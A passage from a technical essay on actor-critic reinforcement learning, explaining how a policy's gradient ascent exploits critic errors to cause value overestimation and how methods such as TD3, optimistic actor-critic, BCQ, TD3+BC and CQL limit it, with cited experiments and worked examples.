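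If no recorded transition contains the payoff, bootstrapping has no value to pass back to earlier steps. The critic's estimate may still slope toward the first step of the plan, but only by accident, as in the drift experiment, or through generalization. For instance, a critic trained on many tasks in which pressing buttons led to reward might give a high estimate for reaching toward a new button.

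The sampled-behavior argument is therefore much stronger for long strategies than for single actions. It is weakest on generalization, because a critic might learn enough about how states lead to one another to provide a useful slope toward behavior that was never sampled. Several experiments are relevant to this possibility.

### Joining recorded pieces into a new plan

In one recorded episode, a robot might turn a door handle and stop. In another, it might start with the handle already turned, pull the door open and receive a reward. No episode contains the whole sequence, but training can join the two parts, which is called stitching. The critic first learns that pulling is valuable once the handle has turned, and the actor learns to pull. The critic's targets then give turning the handle a high value too. Stitching needs at least one recorded reward, and the actor has to learn the second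 part before the first gets a high value.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested stitching with boxes on a grid. In one setting, the system practiced moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, then was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, some boxes were already in place during training, but the system had to move all of them in the test. Learning by bootstrapping worked slightly better than learning from complete recorded returns, but making the critic larger mattered more than the choice of method.

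Stitching in the diagonal task broke down quickly as the number of boxes grew. One reason is that the system could carry one box onward while leaving others in the middle quarter, an arrangement that never occurred in training. The systems used the critic's estimates to choose among six discrete actions, so the experiment shows what critics can represent but not whether an actor could find the best actions by following the critic's gradient.

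In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained an actor using the goal-reaching critics of contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL). A simulated four-legged robot practiced only with goals up to 3 units from its starting point, then was tested on goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. The robot reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, with 4-layer networks, but sometimes reached the hardest with 64-layer networks.

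Plots of the critics in a similar maze suggest why. The 4-layer critic gave high values to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, so following its slope would lead a robot into the wall. The 64-layer critic's high values followed the path through the maze. A deeper critic's slope can therefore point the right way over a longer distance than any single practice task covered.

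But depth did not make up for missing experience. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was deep and explored widely, but both did about equally badly when it was shallow and explored little. Extra depth also helped little on fixed datasets, and did not help soft actor-critic or TD3 with relabeled goals. The improvement therefore depended on training the critic contrastively and on new experience, not on the critic gradient alone.

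### Heading for a goal that no run has reached

The sampled-behavior argument faces a harder test when an actor must make progress toward an outcome that has never occurred. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of a goal, such as a lid resting on a box, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The critic is the dot product φ(s,a)·ψ(g) of two learned vectors, one for the current state and action and one for a goal. Training raises this product when the recorded trajectory later reached g and lowers it for unrelated states. The actor learns to choose actions that make the product large, with an entropy bonus like soft actor-critic's.

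Random actions never reached the goal in 600,000 episodes on any of the three arm tasks. The contrastive method first reached it after an average of 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for moving a block between bins and 15,895 for inserting a peg. Before any success, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. One run solved the block task by flicking the block into the other bin, and another by lifting it.

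A strict version of the sampled-behavior argument would not predict this, because the actor improved toward an outcome it had not yet produced. But the arm progressed through intermediate skills, and it executed each one and added the results to the buffer before the next appeared. The critic's slope influenced which actions the arm tried, which made the search far faster than one driven by random noise.

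Critic gradients alone were also not enough. Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goals, even with a detailed reward for progress. Liu and colleagues found that their own method was no longer effective when they replaced the inner product of two vectors with an ordinary network that takes the state, action and goal together. When they gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it appeared to head toward the goal, got stuck and left many places unexplored.

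Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Early in training, the learned representations of nearly all states are similar to the goal's. When the agent visits a region without finding the goal, training makes that region's representations less similar to the goal's. The actor favors states whose representations are still similar, which are usually ones the agent has not visited. After the first success, the representations of states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent returns to those states.

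On this account, the slope toward unvisited places comes from an initial overestimate that visits gradually correct, not from knowledge that the goal is there. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room in a maze the same numbers as the goal. The agent then visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured to it even in episodes where it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided it and found another route.

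A version of the method without neural networks, which stored a list of numbers for each state in a table, still explored well on a small puzzle. Another version, which stored only a single similarity score for each state and goal, needed about 100 times as many samples. The efficient exploration therefore came from how the lists represent similarities between states, not from a neural network's generalization.

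In all of these goal-reaching experiments, the researchers specified a goal and gave it to the critic as an input. An ordinary critic in DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic estimates only the total reward, and it receives no description of a payoff that was never recorded. To reproduce the result with Turner's button, someone would have to give the system an observation of the captured button and train it to reach that state.

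## How the actor exploits errors in the critic

In the maze experiments, an initial overestimate drew the agent toward places it had not visited, and visiting them corrected the estimate. DDPG and its successors also create new overestimates, because each update moves the actor toward torques that the critic rates highly, whether or not those ratings are accurate. These overestimates arise even when the critic's errors average to zero.

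### How zero-mean errors become a positive bias

Suppose the best torque in some state is 0, and the actor already outputs it. Relative to the value of applying zero torque, the true value of applying torque a is −a²/2. The critic's estimate is −a²/2 + ea, where e is an error in its slope, equally likely to be +1 or −1. At any fixed torque, the error in the estimate averages to zero. At a torque of 0.1, for instance, the estimate is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half.

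The actor's torque, however, depends on e. The critic's slope at 0 is e, so an update with a step size of 0.1 moves the actor to 0.1e. The critic's estimate there is −0.005 + 0.1e². Since e² is 1 for either sign of e, the estimate always rises to +0.095, while the true value falls to −0.005. The update has made the policy slightly worse, and the critic now overestimates its value by 0.1.

The gap after one step is the step size times e², so doubling the error quadruples the gap. The gaps from separate components of the action add up, so if an action had 20 components, each with an independent error of this kind, the total gap would be 2.

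A random step would not create this bias. If noise moved the torque to +0.1 or −0.1 regardless of e, the critic would be too low there as often as too high. The gradient step creates the bias because it always moves the torque in the direction where the error raises the estimate.

Bootstrapping then spreads the gap to other states. The critic's target for the previous state contains its estimate at the actor's torque, so that target is too high as well. If a new gap of 0.1 arises at every step and no data corrects it, the total is

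0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

The total depends heavily on the discount factor, and would be only 1 with γ at 0.9. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, derives the general rule that if each critic update leaves a small error, the critic estimates the discounted sum of future rewards plus the discounted sum of those errors.

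### What "exploit" means

The actor needs no information about the critic's errors to exploit them, because gradient ascent is enough. In the example above, the actor is a single number with no representation of the critic, yet every update moves it toward a torque that the critic overrates. The same is true of a large actor network, which takes the state as input. If someone deleted the critic after training, the actor would still output the overrated torque.

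*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes the actor's training as a "quasi adversarial search for overestimated values". The phrase compares it to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a program follows the classifier's gradient to find a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The paper adds "quasi" because such an attack has to stay close to the original picture, while nothing in the actor's update keeps the actor's choice close to a recorded action.

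Exploiting an error in the critic is also different from exploiting a flaw in the reward. A robot that finds a loophole in a badly written reward function collects more reward. In the example, the joint collects less reward, and only the critic's estimate goes up. A more accurate critic would solve the problem in the example, but it could make a loophole in the reward easier to find.

### A proof for small steps

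Researchers have known since 1993 that Q-learning overestimates values when it picks the highest of several noisy estimates. If ten torques all have a true value of 0 and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) shows the effect in a simulation that adds zero-mean noise to the Q-values whenever it computes a target. The estimates converged above the optimal values.

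An actor trained by gradient steps does not pick the highest estimate, so it was less clear that its training would also lead to overestimated values. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under some assumptions. They compared two small updates of the same length to the same actor. The critic-guided update follows the critic's slope, and the truly guided update follows the slope of the true Q-function, which is unknown in practice.

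If the steps are short enough, no other step of that length raises the critic's estimate more than the critic-guided one, and no other raises the true value more than the truly guided one. The proof also assumes that the critic's average estimate for the truly guided actor is at least as high as that actor's true value. Writing Q̂ for the critic and Q for the true function, these facts give

Q̂(critic-guided) ≥ Q̂(truly guided) ≥ Q(truly guided) ≥ Q(critic-guided).

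So the critic's estimate for the actor that it has just guided is at least as high as that actor's true value. In the example, the four numbers are 0.095, 0, 0 and −0.005, because an actor that followed the true slope would stay at the best torque. (The true slope is zero there, so the example does not strictly meet the requirement of equal steps, but the inequalities still hold.)

The assumption in the middle of the chain is strong. A critic that rates every torque 5 too low would violate it, and would still be 4.9 too low after one actor step in the example. The proof therefore does not show that every critic in DDPG overestimates. Nor does it establish the size of the gap, which could be zero. If the two steps have different lengths, the supplement to the paper needs the stricter condition that the critic's average estimate equals the true value for all actors along the first part of the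 path toward the truly guided one.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, gives an upper limit on the size of the bias for soft actor-critic's kind of update. Treating the critic's estimates as random with variance σ², Özalp shows that one round of bootstrapping adds at most

γ/(2α̃) × the largest σ² among the actions at the next state,

averaged over next states. Here α̃ is a temperature that is lower the more fully the actor adapts to each new version of the critic. With γ at 0.99 and α̃ at 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 allows a bias of about 0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.2 allows about 0.2. As in the example, doubling the error quadruples the effect. The limit also gets looser as the actor learns faster, which fits the idea that the actor's search causes the bias.

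### DDPG's estimates against its actual returns

To see whether the bias occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which they ran with the current policy from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both robots.

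A second experiment on Hopper separated the critic's own errors from the actor's response to them. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with target copies that changed at different speeds, including critics with no slow copies. When the policy was fixed, the value estimates converged to similar levels at every speed, although they fluctuated more without slow copies. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge. In this test, bootstrapping from its own estimates did not make the critic diverge unless an actor was also being trained to maximize those estimates.

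Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. An inflated estimate draws the actor to a poor torque, the critic's targets then include that estimate, and the higher targets can raise it further at the next update. Underestimates do not feed back in the same way, because the actor moves away from underestimated torques and their values drop out of the targets. A good torque may therefore go untried for a long time if the critic underestimates it.

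Overestimation harms the policy when the critic's estimates are too high at some torques but not others, or in only some of the states that the robot can choose to enter. Adding 10 to the estimate for every state and torque would leave the critic's slopes, and therefore the actor's updates, unchanged.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of overestimation and performance in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They trained 64 versions of soft actor-critic on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs for each combination and either 2 or 16 updates per control step. They measured overestimation as the critic's estimate minus the average return of five simulated continuations. In both collections of tasks, overestimation correlated more strongly with performance than anything else they measured, and versions that overestimated more tended to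 score lower.

Two tasks with a simulated dog were an exception. Overestimation was highest there, but the size of the critic's weight gradients correlated with the scores more strongly than overestimation did. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance only after more basic training problems are under control. Their result is also a correlation, and unstable training could cause both inflated estimates and poor scores.

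### When the robot can test the overrated torque

Ordinary training soon tests the critic's prediction on the joint. If e is +1, the joint applies a torque of 0.1, the outcome is −0.005 instead of the predicted +0.095, and the next critic update lowers the estimate. Because the actor moves toward overrated torques, it produces the data most needed to correct the critic.

In a problem with a single decision and no bootstrapping, a policy that picks the actions with the highest estimates collects examples of exactly the actions whose estimates are too high, and training on the outcomes brings those estimates down. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*.

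An error can even be useful. If the critic overrates a torque that the joint has never applied, the actor tries it, and it may turn out to be good. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* compares this to "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a strategy that rates unfamiliar actions generously so that the system will try them. Özalp argues on similar grounds that training should not penalize an action just because the critic has little data on it, since those actions are the ones worth trying.

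### When the data is fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the joint never applies the new torque, so the critic's error in the example is never corrected. The actor keeps climbing until it reaches the critic's peak at a = e, where the critic's estimate is +0.5 and the true value is −0.5, a gap of 1. If the same gap arose at every step with γ = 0.99, bootstrapping would accumulate it to a total of 100. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the central difficulty of learning from fixed data, because bootstrapping keeps adding to errors and no new actions or rewards arrive to correct them.

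*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* traces extrapolation error to three sources:

- The data may contain no torques near the one the actor now outputs, in which case the estimate there can be arbitrarily wrong.
- If the outcome of a torque is partly random, a few recordings may give a misleading picture of the probabilities.
- Training gives each transition equal weight, so the critic fits best where the data is dense, which may not be where the current actor goes.

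To measure the consequences, the paper trained DDPG on data from another DDPG agent on Hopper, with five random seeds. The agent being trained never interacted with the simulator except for evaluation. There were three kinds of data:

- For the "final buffer" test, the other agent trained for a million steps with a lot of exploration noise (a standard deviation of 0.5), and the new agent then trained on everything it had recorded.
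- For the "concurrent" test, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing buffer, but only one of them chose the actions. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.
- For the "imitation" test, a fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million transitions.

In all three tests, the agent that could not act did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data. Its value estimates were very unstable with the final buffer, even though that buffer was large and varied. Its failure on the expert's data began when it chose torques that the expert would not have chosen.

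Expert data can be poor training data for a critic because it contains few mistakes. If an expert always applies a torque close to 0.7 in some state, the recordings show that 0.7 works but give no evidence that 1.5 would fail. The critic's slope at 0.7 then depends mostly on how the network happens to generalize.

The paper's supplement illustrates this with a problem small enough to solve by hand, with two states and two actions. Action a₁ earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and everything else earns 0. The best policy takes a₁ in the first state, takes a₀ in the second to return to the first, and repeats. The data consists of one round of this policy. An older method estimates an action's value from the most similar recordings of that action. Because each action was recorded only once, the method assigns it the same value in both states. With γ at 0.99, a₁ gets about 50.3 and a₀ about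 49.7. The resulting policy takes a₁ in both states, which is wrong in the second, even though every recorded action was optimal. This method has no neural network and no actor, so the error comes from extrapolating to state-action pairs without data.

The concurrent test is the most informative of the three because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The amount and variety of the data therefore can't explain why one did worse in every trial. The agent that collected the data had stable value estimates, while the other's diverged. The paper attributes this to differences between the two agents' initial policies. Whenever the acting agent's critic overrated a torque, that agent tried it and recorded the result. The other agent's critic overrated different torques, which neither agent tried.

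*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced this result with DQN, the video-game system from Turner's discussion, on 57 Atari games. The passive copy generally failed to learn from data that was good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active one usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 percent of states on average.

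DQN can suffer from untested estimates even though it has no actor and computes no action gradient. Strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games. In the rest, the passive copy presumably did badly because its critic ranked the actions wrongly, which a critic can do without overestimating their values.

DDPG can sometimes learn from fixed data. It learned two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of entirely random actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* explains that random actions cover most of what can happen in such small tasks. The quality of the recorded behavior matters less than whether the data covers the torques that the actor will output.

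### Where online correction falls short

Even when a robot can test its actions, the critic's error is corrected only after the robot has acted on it. The robot must apply the overrated torque at least once, and perhaps several times before the critic's estimate falls far enough for the actor to stop choosing it. A simulator can restart, but a real arm may be damaged. This makes the sampled-behavior argument less reassuring.

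The robot also tests its torques only in the states it visits now, not in the older states that remain in the buffer. *MAD-TD* gives an example in which the buffer covers both an old and a new policy well, but has no record of the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited. The critic still uses its estimate for that state and action to update its estimates for earlier states, although no recorded outcome supports the estimate it uses.

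Voelcker and colleagues measured this error in TD3 as it learned to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5 percent of the transitions as validation data. They also reset the simulator to the states in that data, applied the current actor's action in each, and recorded what happened. The critic's error was higher on the validation data than on its training data, and higher still on the current actor's actions. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the difference between the last two, because the critic had trained on neither. The critic was least accurate on the actions whose estimates go into its targets, even though this version of TD3 already included the most common protections against overestimation.

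Bootstrapping can also spread errors from other states to a frequently visited one. Suppose the critic overrates state s′ by 5. Each time the joint passes from s to s′, the target for s is 4.95 too high, and training moves the estimate for s toward that value. More visits to s won't correct the error until the estimate for s′ improves.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Every episode starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and collects a reward at one of four leaves. The program visits the root in every episode but each leaf less often, so the leaves' errors are the slowest to disappear, and the states above them keep learning from wrong targets. The network also treats some states as similar, so a bad update to one state can spoil a correct value at another. If the program updates the leaves first and works upward, it needs only a few rounds.

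They then tested Q-learning on larger problems, giving the algorithm every possible transition to rule out poor exploration as a cause of error. The policy only determined how much weight each transition received. For long periods, the critic's error grew most in the states that the policy visited most. When they weighted transitions by how often the current policy visited them, the error sometimes settled well above zero, although the network could represent the correct values. Weighting by the visits of all past policies, as a replay buffer does, led to this outcome less often but could still be unstable.

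Kumar and colleagues also prove that for one family of trees of depth H, the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, which is about 38,000 when γ is 0.9 and H is 100. These trees are a worst case, and the proof concerns Q-learning, not an actor that follows the critic's slope. But DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic also compute their targets by bootstrapping, so collecting new data does not guarantee that their critics improve.

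### Many updates between outcomes

The update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates per control step. DDPG and TD3 normally use a ratio of 1. A higher ratio gets more learning out of each trial, which is attractive when trials on a real robot are slow or expensive. It also lets the actor move further before the next outcome arrives. In the example with e = +1, repeating the actor's update with an unchanged critic gives these values:

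| Actor updates before the next outcome | Actor's torque | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.57 | +0.41 | −0.16 |
| 16 | 0.81 | +0.48 | −0.33 |
| 32 | 0.97 | +0.50 | −0.47 |

In a real algorithm, the critic also changes with each update, and bootstrapping can make its errors larger. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues studied an extreme case. They collected 1,000 random samples from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then trained soft actor-critic only on those samples for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before starting normal training.

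The critic's estimates started out reasonable and then diverged drastically, even for the states and actions in the data. The more updates the agent had made before normal training, the longer it took to start learning. Hussing and colleagues found that such agents can recover, but that new data takes a long time to bring the extreme values back down. Earlier researchers had concluded that these agents lose the ability to learn altogether.

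Hussing and colleagues suspected that overrated actions outside the data had started the divergence. To test this, they added an imitation term that kept the actor close to the recorded actions during the initial updates. The divergence became much smaller but did not disappear, so the actor's search was a major cause but not the only one. They believe that the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, amplifies the problem. It carries momentum from one update to the next, so a few large errors can keep pushing the estimates up. If they are right, part of the divergence is a failure of neural network training, in addition to the statistical bias in the example with e.

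Ordinary training can diverge in the same way. Hussing and colleagues trained soft actor-critic to make a simulated humanoid run, with 32 updates per control step. In five runs, the critic's estimates diverged at unpredictable times, not just early on when data was scarce. They conclude that how well the data covers the possible states and actions matters, not how much data there is. The estimates were wrong even for transitions in the buffer, so storing the correct outcome did not guarantee that the critic would fit it.

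*MAD-TD* reports a milder version of the problem for TD3 on the walking dog task. Overestimation grew as the ratio rose from 1 to 8 to 16. New data kept the estimates from diverging completely, but a severe overestimate early in training took a long time to fade.

Voelcker and colleagues then tested whether the critic's errors arose because the training data lacked outcomes for the current actor's actions. They trained a model to predict the next state and reward, and replaced 5 percent of each training batch with transitions the model predicted for the current actor's actions in recorded states. This eliminated the critic's extra error on those actions and the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, raising the update ratio had previously left performance flat or made it worse, but with the predicted transitions it improved performance or left it unchanged.

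When the model instead predicted the outcomes of random actions, performance fell almost to the level without any predictions. The benefit therefore came mostly from giving the critic outcomes for the actions that the actor's search had found, not just from the extra data.

The model makes mistakes too, but Voelcker and colleagues expect them to do less harm, because updates move the actor toward actions that the critic overrates rather than actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. They also keep the share of predicted transitions small to limit the influence of the model's mistakes on the critic.

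## How double critics, smoothing and data constraints limit the exploitation

A learned model can predict the outcomes of actions the actor finds, but most critic-gradient methods don't have one. They limit the actor's exploitation of critic errors with less computation, by making the critic's targets more conservative, keeping the actor near the data, or restricting how steeply the critic's value estimates can rise.

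TD3 makes the targets more cautious. It trains two critics from different random starting weights, both toward the target

y = r + γ · min( Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã) ), with ã = μ′(s′) + ε,

where Q′₁, Q′₂ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the two critics and the actor, and ε is a small random noise. The actor follows the slope of the first critic only, and it takes one step for every two critic updates. The minimum, the noise and the delay each address a different error.

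### The smaller of two estimates

In the earlier example, the critic's slope error was equally likely to be +1 or −1, and one actor step led to a torque with an estimated value of +0.095 and a true value of −0.005. If a second critic has its own slope error, its estimate at that torque is +0.095 when the two errors have the same sign and −0.105 when they have opposite signs. The smaller of the two estimates is therefore equally likely to be +0.095 or −0.105, and its average is −0.005, the true value.

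The bias disappears only because the errors are independent. If they had the same sign three times out of four, the minimum would still be 0.05 too high on average, and if they always matched, the second critic would add nothing. TD3's critics share a replay buffer and a target, so an inflated estimate in the target affects both.

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried two older Q-learning remedies for overestimation. One uses the slow copy of the critic to rate the current actor's action. The actor changed so gradually that the critic and its copy were nearly identical, and the overestimation was similar to DDPG's. The other trains two actors and two critics, and rates each actor's action with the other actor's critic. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates ensures that the target never exceeds what the first critic alone would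 have given.

The minimum of the two critics' estimates can also be too low. If both critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 at some action, the smaller estimate averages 0.056 below the true value. With γ at 0.99, repeating this shortfall at every step could add up to about 5.6. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates far preferable to overestimates, because the actor's search does not spread them in the same way. A 2026 text also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes underestimates as usually less dangerous, although they may slow improvement.

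### Noise in the target and a slower actor

A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. Suppose that at the next state, the critic overestimates the value of every torque within 0.05 of the actor's choice by 5 points. Without noise, the full 5 points enter the target for the previous state. When TD3 computes the target, it adds noise to the actor's torque with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at ±0.5. Only about 20 percent of the noisy torques fall within the overestimated range, so the error adds about 1 point on average. Soft actor-critic gets a similar effect because it draws the target action at random from its policy.

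Smoothing limits how much of the error spreads to other states, but it doesn't remove the spike. The actor's update still uses the critic's slope at the exact torque, so the actor can stay on the spike until the robot applies that torque and records the result. Smoothing also lowers the estimated value of real narrow peaks, such as a grip that works only at a precise angle.

TD3 updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic more time to fit its targets and correct its errors before the actor changes again. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce the errors further. They stopped at two because their critics trained only once per control step, and a longer delay would have left the actor with too few updates.

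### What the 2018 ablation showed

To measure the effect of each change, Fujimoto and colleagues removed them from TD3 one at a time. They also tested a retuned DDPG, which had TD3's network design, learning settings and exploration noise but none of the three changes. These are average returns near the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
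|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the double critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,590 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the double critic | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On Ant, the four-legged walker, removing the double critic from TD3 cuts the return by 80 percent, and adding it to retuned DDPG recovers most of TD3's score. On HalfCheetah, the running cheetah, removing it makes no clear difference, and adding it to retuned DDPG lowers the return by almost 2,000. The highest HalfCheetah score in the comparison, 10,307, came from a version of TD3 that replaced the minimum of the two critics with the first of the two older remedies, which had barely reduced overestimation.

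The changes also depend on one another. On Hopper, no single change raised retuned DDPG's return above 1,465, but removing any one of them from TD3 lowered the return by about 900 or more. A change's effect in one combination is therefore weak evidence of its effect in another.

Part of TD3's lead over DDPG comes from tuning. In a comparison of the best average return during training, OpenAI's baseline code for DDPG reached 3,306 on HalfCheetah, retuned DDPG reached 8,577 and TD3 reached 9,637, so retuning alone closed about five sixths of the gap. Retuning closed none of the gap on Ant, where the baseline code scored 1,005, retuned DDPG 889 and TD3 4,372.

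### When pessimism keeps the actor from learning

The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the difference between them. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to interpret the minimum of the two critics' estimates as a lower confidence bound, meaning the average estimate minus a penalty for the critics' disagreement. The paper then describes a harmful side effect of using this minimum.

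Suppose the true value rises with torque. The first critic's estimate also rises, by 2 per unit, but the second critic's wrongly falls by 4 per unit, and the two cross at a torque of 0.5. The first critic gives the smaller estimate below 0.5 and the second gives it above, so the minimum peaks at 0.5 even though neither critic has a peak there. Soft actor-critic trains its actor to increase this minimum, so the policy settles near 0.5 and its spread narrows. The joint then rarely applies torques such as 0.8, where the outcome would show that the second critic is wrong. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. The entropy bonus keeps some spread in the policy, but it does not direct the joint to the torques where the critics disagree.

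TD3's actor would avoid this trap because it follows only the first critic's gradient, but that critic still learns from targets that use the minimum of the two target critics. Critics also tend to disagree most where they have little data, so the penalty keeps the actor near actions the joint has already tried. Because of this pessimism, the sampled-behavior argument describes these algorithms better than the action gradient alone would suggest.

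There is little direct evidence of how often the trap occurs. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower bound and the policy at six randomly chosen states from soft actor-critic's training on Ant, and pointed to one as an example of it.

Their remedy, optimistic actor-critic, separates learning from exploration. The actor still trains on a lower bound. To choose what the robot actually does, the program uses an upper bound, the average estimate plus β times the disagreement, and shifts the policy's mean in the direction in which this bound rises. The shift is as large as possible without the KL divergence from the actor's policy exceeding a limit δ. For a single joint, the solution is

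μ_E = μ + √(2δ) · σ · (sign of the upper bound's slope),

with the spread σ unchanged.

In the example, suppose the actor's mean is 0.51 and its spread is 0.1. The average of the two critics falls by 1 per unit of torque, and their disagreement rises by 3. With β at its tuned value of 4.66, the upper bound rises by about 13 per unit, so the program explores upward. The tuned value of √(2δ) is 6.86, so the mean moves by 0.69 to a torque of 1.2, which the actor's own policy would almost never draw. (With several joints, the formula divides the shift among them.) If the actor's mean were 0.49, the program would explore downward instead, to about −0.2, where the second critic's estimate is far too high. In both cases, the joint applies a torque on which the critics disagree, and the outcome helps to correct them. The upper bound never enters the critics' targets.

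On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that Ciosek and colleagues had not used for tuning, optimistic actor-critic reached 5,033 ± 147 and soft actor-critic 4,586 ± 117 (90 percent confidence intervals). Optimistic actor-critic did somewhat better on Ant and the same on Walker2d, and results on HalfCheetah varied too much to rank the methods. Shifting exploration toward the lower bound instead reduced performance on Humanoid but had little or no effect on the other tasks. Seeking out disagreement therefore clearly helped on only one of the five tasks.

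Another response is to adjust the amount of pessimism during training. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) measured the bias of two soft actor-critic variants over ten runs each and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and random seeds. They take this as proof that no fixed penalty can be right. Their method subtracts β times the average gap between critics from the critics' mean estimate, and β = 0.5 with two critics reproduces TD3's minimum. It raises β if the targets are higher on average than the critics' estimates for recorded actions, and lowers β if the targets are lower. This assumes that the estimates for recorded actions are roughly unbiased, but the previous section described cases where they were not.

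With this method, soft actor-critic reached a return of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times as fast as the ordinary version. But the method did not transfer well. When Nauman and colleagues compared 64 variants, it was the least robust intervention in both collections of tasks.

### Four constraints for fixed data

Optimistic exploration is useless if the robot cannot act. Methods for fixed data instead constrain the actor or the critic to the recorded actions, some more strictly than others.

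**BCQ** (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, limits which actions the policy can consider. It trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, draws n candidates from it for the current state, and adjusts each by at most Φ with a small network. That network is trained by gradient ascent on the critic's estimate, as DDPG's actor is. The policy then takes the adjusted candidate with the highest estimated value.

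Suppose the candidates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.85, and Φ is 0.05. The policy can go no higher than 0.9, even if the critic assigns a very high value to 1.7. BCQ imitates the data when there is one candidate and Φ is zero, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and Φ increase. The limit depends on the accuracy of the generative model. If the model produces a torque of 1.5 that nobody recorded, the policy can reach 1.55.

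BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all the paper's tests, including the three kinds of data on which DDPG failed. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the expert's data. In a further test, BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy expert that collected its data, which acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. The paper also proves that, in a finite environment without randomness, a table-based version trained on complete trajectories does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state.

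**TD3+BC**, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, has no hard limit. Its actor maximizes

λ · Q(s, μ(s)) − (μ(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's estimates, so that the scale of the rewards does not matter. If a state has one recorded torque, the actor settles where the distance from it equals λ times the critic's slope, divided by 2. With estimates averaging 9 in size, λ is 0.28, and a slope of 4 moves the actor 0.56 away from the data. A false slope of 8 would move it twice as far. The cloning term therefore restrains the actor least where the critic's errors are steepest.

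*B3C* (2025), a method for several agents learning together from fixed data, combines the cloning term with a limit on the critic. It clips the critic's targets at the highest return in the dataset, or at a multiple of that return. If the highest return is −6 and the cap is set there, no target can exceed −6. The cap stops estimates from growing without bound, but the actor can still exploit false peaks in the critic that lie below it.

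**CQL** (conservative Q-learning) leaves the actor free and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the critic's training loss, proportional to

log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, a_recorded).

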